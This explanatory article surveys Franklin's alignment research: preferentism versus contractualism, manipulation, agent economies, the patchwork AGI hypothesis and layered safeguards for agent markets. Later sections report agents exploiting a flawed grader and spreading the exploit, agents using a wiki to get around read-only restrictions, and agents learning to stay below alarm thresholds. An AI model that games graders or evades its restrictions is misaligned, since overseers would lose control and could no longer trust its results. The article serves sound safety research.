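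Another reply is to idealise preferences by asking what people would want if they were informed, unbiased and free from addiction. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), to which Franklin was a core contributor, argues that this brings in outside norms, because someone has to decide what counts as full information or as a distorting condition. It makes the same criticism of meta-preferences, which Franklin's 2022 paper had used to decide whether preference changes are permissible. The objection has force, but it also applies to contractualism, because someone has to decide what makes a hypothetical negotiation fair.

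Preferentists can also point out that people negotiate norms based on what they want. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) largely accept this in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. They define a good agreement by mutual benefit, which they measure by people's preferences or welfare. In one version, an AI system looks for the arrangement that maximizes the product of everyone's gains, with each person's gain measured against having no agreement.

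Suppose one rule gives two neighbours gains of 6 and 1, and another gives them 3 each. The first rule wins by 7 to 6 if the gains are added, but the second wins by 9 to 6 if they are multiplied. Multiplying also picks the same rule if one neighbour's scale is doubled, so nobody has to compare the size of one person's gain with another's. The formula still uses preferences as an input, but it favours agreements that benefit everyone. It also gives each person a utility function, which the 2024 paper had criticised as a way to represent what people value.

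Real negotiations are slow, so Levine and colleagues want AI systems to use rules in ordinary cases and simulate a negotiation in unusual or high-stakes ones. They tested this with 240 cases that an AI agent might face, half of them easy and half hard. In the hard cases, benefiting everyone meant breaking a common rule, such as the rule against using other people's property without permission. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but produced the most text. Letting the model choose between the two methods gave a compromise between accuracy and length of output. However, the researchers defined the correct answers as those an ideal negotiation would produce, which favoured the models that simulated one.

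### Later work

Several papers from 2026 accept much of the criticism of preferences as an alignment target. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) uses the term "preferentist" and criticises training methods that treat preferences as uniform and unchanging. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that RLHF cannot distinguish a deep moral commitment from a superficial preference.

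These researchers agree less about the solution. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had welcomed methods that train AI on written principles as a step towards role-based norms. A year later, Edelman and colleagues argued that plain text is too ambiguous. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction "be helpful" could justify giving the answers, refusing, or only explaining the ideas. Edelman and colleagues want "thick" models that also represent why a value matters and how it relates to other values, but describe this approach as "still mostly theoretical".

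Li supports role-based norms but shows that a role can be hard to define. For example, nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and patient advocacy, while doctors focus more on diagnosis and treatment. Combining their views could hide this difference. Li also warns that negotiating norms takes time and organisation, so groups with fewer resources could end up with worse-aligned systems.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects aligning AI with combined preferences because even coherent and locally legitimate preferences can lead a society into dysfunction. Agreed norms could do the same if people base them on those preferences.

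In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) come closest to Franklin's earlier work on preference change. They cite *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* only once, alongside other papers, and do not discuss its role-based norms. They criticise *Full-Stack Alignment* for describing good outcomes without showing how to train a system to produce them. They take the term "meta-preferences" from the 2022 paper, but use it for limits on how an AI system may change people rather than for a person's views about her own preferences.

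One of these limits compares a person's preferences under the system with what they would have been under a baseline. For the jazz fan whose preference for pop rose from 40% to 63.1% in four weeks, the baseline could be a playlist that adapted to her and left her preference at 40%. The weekly differences are then 0, 10, 17.5 and 23.1 percentage points, which add up to 50.6. If the total limit were 30, the service would exceed it in the fourth week. This measure distinguishes changing her taste from learning it, although a real service would have to estimate her preferences.

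The result also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor, who is supposed to change what students think and value. Choosing that baseline means deciding how much influence a good tutor should have, which is a question about the norms of that role.

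## Research on groups of AI agents at Google DeepMind

Franklin worked with Google DeepMind researchers before he joined the company. In April 2024, while still at UCL, he published *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) with 19 co-authors, 14 of them at Google DeepMind. The preferences paper published that November also lists him at UCL, and his papers on groups of AI agents, from September 2025 onwards, list him at Google DeepMind. According to his MATS profile, his work there includes guiding the design and deployment of AI agents.

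### Rational persuasion and manipulation

In their 2024 paper on AI systems that talk to people, El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion as influencing people with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They define manipulation as exploiting people's biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to undermine how people make decisions. Both definitions cover changes to behaviour, beliefs and preferences, the last of which Franklin had asked EU legislators to add.

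The 2024 definition is based only on what a message is likely to do and how. Unlike the definition he had used in that campaign, it does not depend on intention or covertness, so a reviewer could call a message manipulative without knowing why the model produced it.

The paper also separates harm from the process of persuasion from harm from its outcome. Rational persuasion can have a bad outcome. For example, a good argument might convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal that nobody knows the child is allergic to. Manipulation does some harm even when the outcome is good, because it fails to respect the person's autonomy. The paper argues that existing safeguards focus too much on outcomes.

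They admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach might cite good evidence about exercise and shame a client about his body in the same conversation. They suggest training classifiers to detect manipulation, but leave implementing this to future work.

One reason they give for caution is that nobody reviews most conversations between people and chatbots. Human review is even less likely when AI agents deal with each other at high speed.

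### Markets for AI agents

An AI agent pursues goals over many steps, using tools and often dealing with other agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which such agents trade. Tomašev is the first author of this paper and the two later ones on groups of agents described below.

If two people's AI assistants try to book the same holiday flat, one could let the other have it in return for payment in a currency made for agents. It could then spend that currency on something that matters more to its user.

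The paper classifies these economies by whether someone designed them and by how permeable they are, meaning how much events inside them can affect the human economy, and vice versa. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| Origin | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| Emerges by itself | Assistants shop and book travel with their users' money | Agents trade computing time only with each other, because ordinary payment systems are too hard for them to use |
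| Designed | A public body runs a market for agents doing climate research, and people can exchange its currency for money under supervision | A laboratory tests trading agents with play money |

Permeability is a matter of degree, and the authors think a completely sealed economy would be useless beyond experiments. They expect a permeable economy to emerge by default. They worry about a crash that spreads, which they compare to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden market collapse. A separate currency could slow the spread. But no single company or government controls how permeable the whole economy is, so they would have to coordinate to design it.

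They also worry about fairness, because people with better assistants may get better deals. Adapting an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, they propose giving every user the same budget of agent currency, which their assistants would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power. The result is fair if it passes an "envy test", meaning nobody would swap what they got, including unspent currency, for what someone else got.

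For example, Ana and Ben each start with 100 credits and need a hotel room. Ana values the beach hotel at 80 credits and the city hotel at 40, while Ben values them at 60 and 50. Ana gets the beach room for 30 credits and Ben gets the city room for 10. Counting unspent credits, Ana values her result at 150 and Ben's at 130, while Ben values his at 140 and Ana's at 130, so neither wants to swap.

Now suppose Ben's assistant is the better bidder and pushes the price of the beach room up to 70 before settling for the city room. Ana's result is worth only 110 to her, so she would rather have Ben's, and the outcome fails the test even though they had equal budgets. The authors acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more effectively, and that the auction leaves out people who have no agent.

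An auction is also meant to satisfy people's preferences, a goal for AI that Franklin and his co-authors had criticised a year earlier. Equal budgets stop rich users from outbidding everyone else, but protecting a third person whom the winning bid would harm would require rules outside the auction.

The paper also proposes "mission economies", in which the market rewards agents for work on a public goal such as reducing plastic pollution. Governments have tried mission-led policies without agents, and the paper lists criticisms of these policies, including that officials pick winners and that progress on one goal can set back another.

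All of these markets need a way to establish trust. A marketplace could give a seller's agent a digitally signed record of its completed sales, which a buyer's agent could check. Proof that each account belongs to a different human would stop one person from claiming more than one budget.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Three months later, in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues extended their concern from market crashes to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Most safety methods assume that AGI will be a single system, which its developer can test before release. They argue that it may instead appear first in a group of less general agents that pass work to one another, which they call the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Precedents include Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal that very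 capable AI would consist of many limited services.

Their argument is mainly economic. The best models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will use cheaper specialist models and software that sends each task to a suitable one. Shared communication standards make it easier to connect agents. If connecting them remains costly, the network will stay sparse and any patchwork AGI will arrive later.

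Testing the agents one at a time could miss the change because the new ability belongs to the group. The ability might also appear suddenly, when someone introduces better software for dividing up tasks. The paper suggests watching for groups that routinely solve problems in many fields that none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. It also says there may be no clear moment when the ability appears.

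### One task and four agents

The paper gives the example of a group of agents that can produce a financial report none of them could produce alone. Agent A plans the work, agent B searches for news and company filings, agent C extracts the figures, and agent D writes code to analyse the trend. Agent A then writes the summary.

A group of agents can also make a mistake that is hard to attribute to any one member. Suppose A asks for the "latest" revenue. B finds a preliminary figure of $120 million, which the company later corrected to $100 million. C copies the figure accurately. D compares it with last year's $100 million and correctly calculates growth of 20%. A then reports strong growth when revenue had not grown. Each agent might pass a test of its individual skill, because the error comes from an ambiguous request that none of them questioned.

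Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero discuss this kind of failure in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). They borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, meaning the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Current models comply with most requests that don't trigger a safety filter, so small misunderstandings can pass down a chain of agents. If each of the four handovers in the example preserved the intended meaning 95% of the time, and nobody corrected errors, the chain would preserve it about 81% of the time, or about 60% with ten handovers.

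The paper argues that agents should stop and ask when a request is permitted but ambiguous. It distinguishes delegation from merely splitting up a task, because delegation also transfers authority and responsibility. How much checking a task needs depends partly on whether someone can verify the result and undo it. For instance, an agent could draft an email with little supervision, but sending it is irreversible. The paper also covers AI systems that delegate to people, and notes that software that manages ride-hailing drivers has been linked to stress and worse jobs.

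*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves mathematically that two agents can each be safe on every input and still be unsafe together. Certifying each member is therefore not enough to certify a group, although the proof doesn't show how often the problem would occur in practice. The paper also points out that a group can be treated as one bigger agent, so the alternative is to analyse the whole group at once. This would be difficult in an open market where agents come and go.

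### Rules for an agent market

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers of protection. The table shows how one safeguard from each layer would apply to the financial report, along with a weakness that Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge.

| Layer | Safeguard in the example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | B pays a deposit and loses it if an independent overseer finds negligence | Someone could manipulate the AI judges that check agents' work |
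| Safety of each agent | C must show that it resists malicious instructions before it can join | Completely containing an individual agent may be impossible |
| Monitoring and oversight | Investigators use the logs to trace the 20% back to the preliminary figure | Agents may learn to stay just below known alarm thresholds |
| Regulation | The law treats the group as it treats a company, and holds it liable as a whole | Powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take control of the central bodies |

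Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and a reputation that determined what work it could get. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading when activity looked dangerous. Agents would also pay for harm they cause others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with material that was 95% redundant with existing entries would pay a high fee, because the extra material would make the database harder for everyone to search.

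Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Franklin and his co-authors suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more. This would work only if buyers valued the certificates or the rules required them.

Franklin and his co-authors say the layers would be robust if their failures were largely uncorrelated. If each of four layers independently missed 10% of dangerous events, all four would miss only one in 10,000. But if the agents, the AI judges and the monitoring software all used the same underlying model, one blind spot could make several layers fail at once, and the share of events that all four missed could be much closer to 10%. They mention that agents may be copies of one model, but mostly as something that helps the agents coordinate. Franklin also co-wrote a 2026 paper on how manipulated online content can mislead agents,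 which The Decoder described in *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*.

None of these three DeepMind papers measures whether the proposed safeguards work, and *Distributional AGI Safety* says that many of them still need to be developed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, announced in June 2026, names that paper first among three that inspired the funding call. Google DeepMind is one of the fund's backers, so the endorsement isn't independent. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says that researchers still lack tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in how groups of agents behave.

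### One hundred agents and a faulty grader

Six Google DeepMind researchers published an experiment on groups of agents around the start of September 2026. They gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read every accepted proof in a shared library. Their instructions prohibited cheating, but only an automated grader enforced this, according to Constantin's *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (2026).

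After 57 minutes, the group had genuinely solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader. The method spread through the library and later through messages, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, gives the researchers' breakdown of how the agents behaved:

- 9% exploited the flaw despite their instructions.
- 5% hesitated at first, then joined in.
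- 24% refused to cheat and raised the alarm, for example by filing reports, posting publicly or proposing fixes.
- 62% never noticed.

Testing agents individually might have revealed the flaw, since one agent discovered it, but would probably have missed the 5% who changed their minds after seeing what others did. Some of them concluded from the accepted proofs that the threat of punishment was a bluff. Others saw that honest work was wasted, because a problem left the pool as soon as any agent "solved" it. This resembles the danger that careless agents will drive out careful ones.

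Some agents cheated and others reported them, even though they all ran the same model. Each had been given a different mathematical persona, but the published accounts don't establish whether that explains the difference. A safety certificate for the model alone would have covered both groups.

The experiment also shows why transparency is not enough without someone who has the power to act. Every agent could read the library that contained the false proofs, and many complained, but they could not stop the cheating and nobody was actively monitoring the private feedback channel.

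A circuit breaker might have helped, since the group's rate of accepted proofs roughly doubled, from 0.65 to 1.26 a minute, when one would expect the remaining problems to be harder. But the researchers didn't test one, and their work was a case study without a controlled comparison. It also didn't test the patchwork hypothesis, because the agents were copies of one model rather than specialists with complementary skills.

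### Whether groups or single models matter more

*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that groups of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe messages between agents more easily than a model's internal workings. This depends on agents using channels that regulators can see. Clark also describes an incident in June 2026 in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. They were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident.

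A more basic objection is that one highly capable model may matter more than any group. Tomašev and colleagues support their hypothesis partly by pointing to the limits of individual models, most of which could not complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. But the paper they cite for this, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* by Kwa and colleagues (2025), also found that the length of tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling roughly every seven months.

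The economic argument could still hold if one expensive model could do the whole job, since a business might prefer cheaper specialists. But the group would then be no more capable than the best model, and tests of that model would already have revealed the dangerous abilities. The authors reply that their safeguards would be useful even if a single system reached AGI first, because several such systems could later interact. Market rules could then help prevent crashes and collusion, but they would not replace testing each model before its release.
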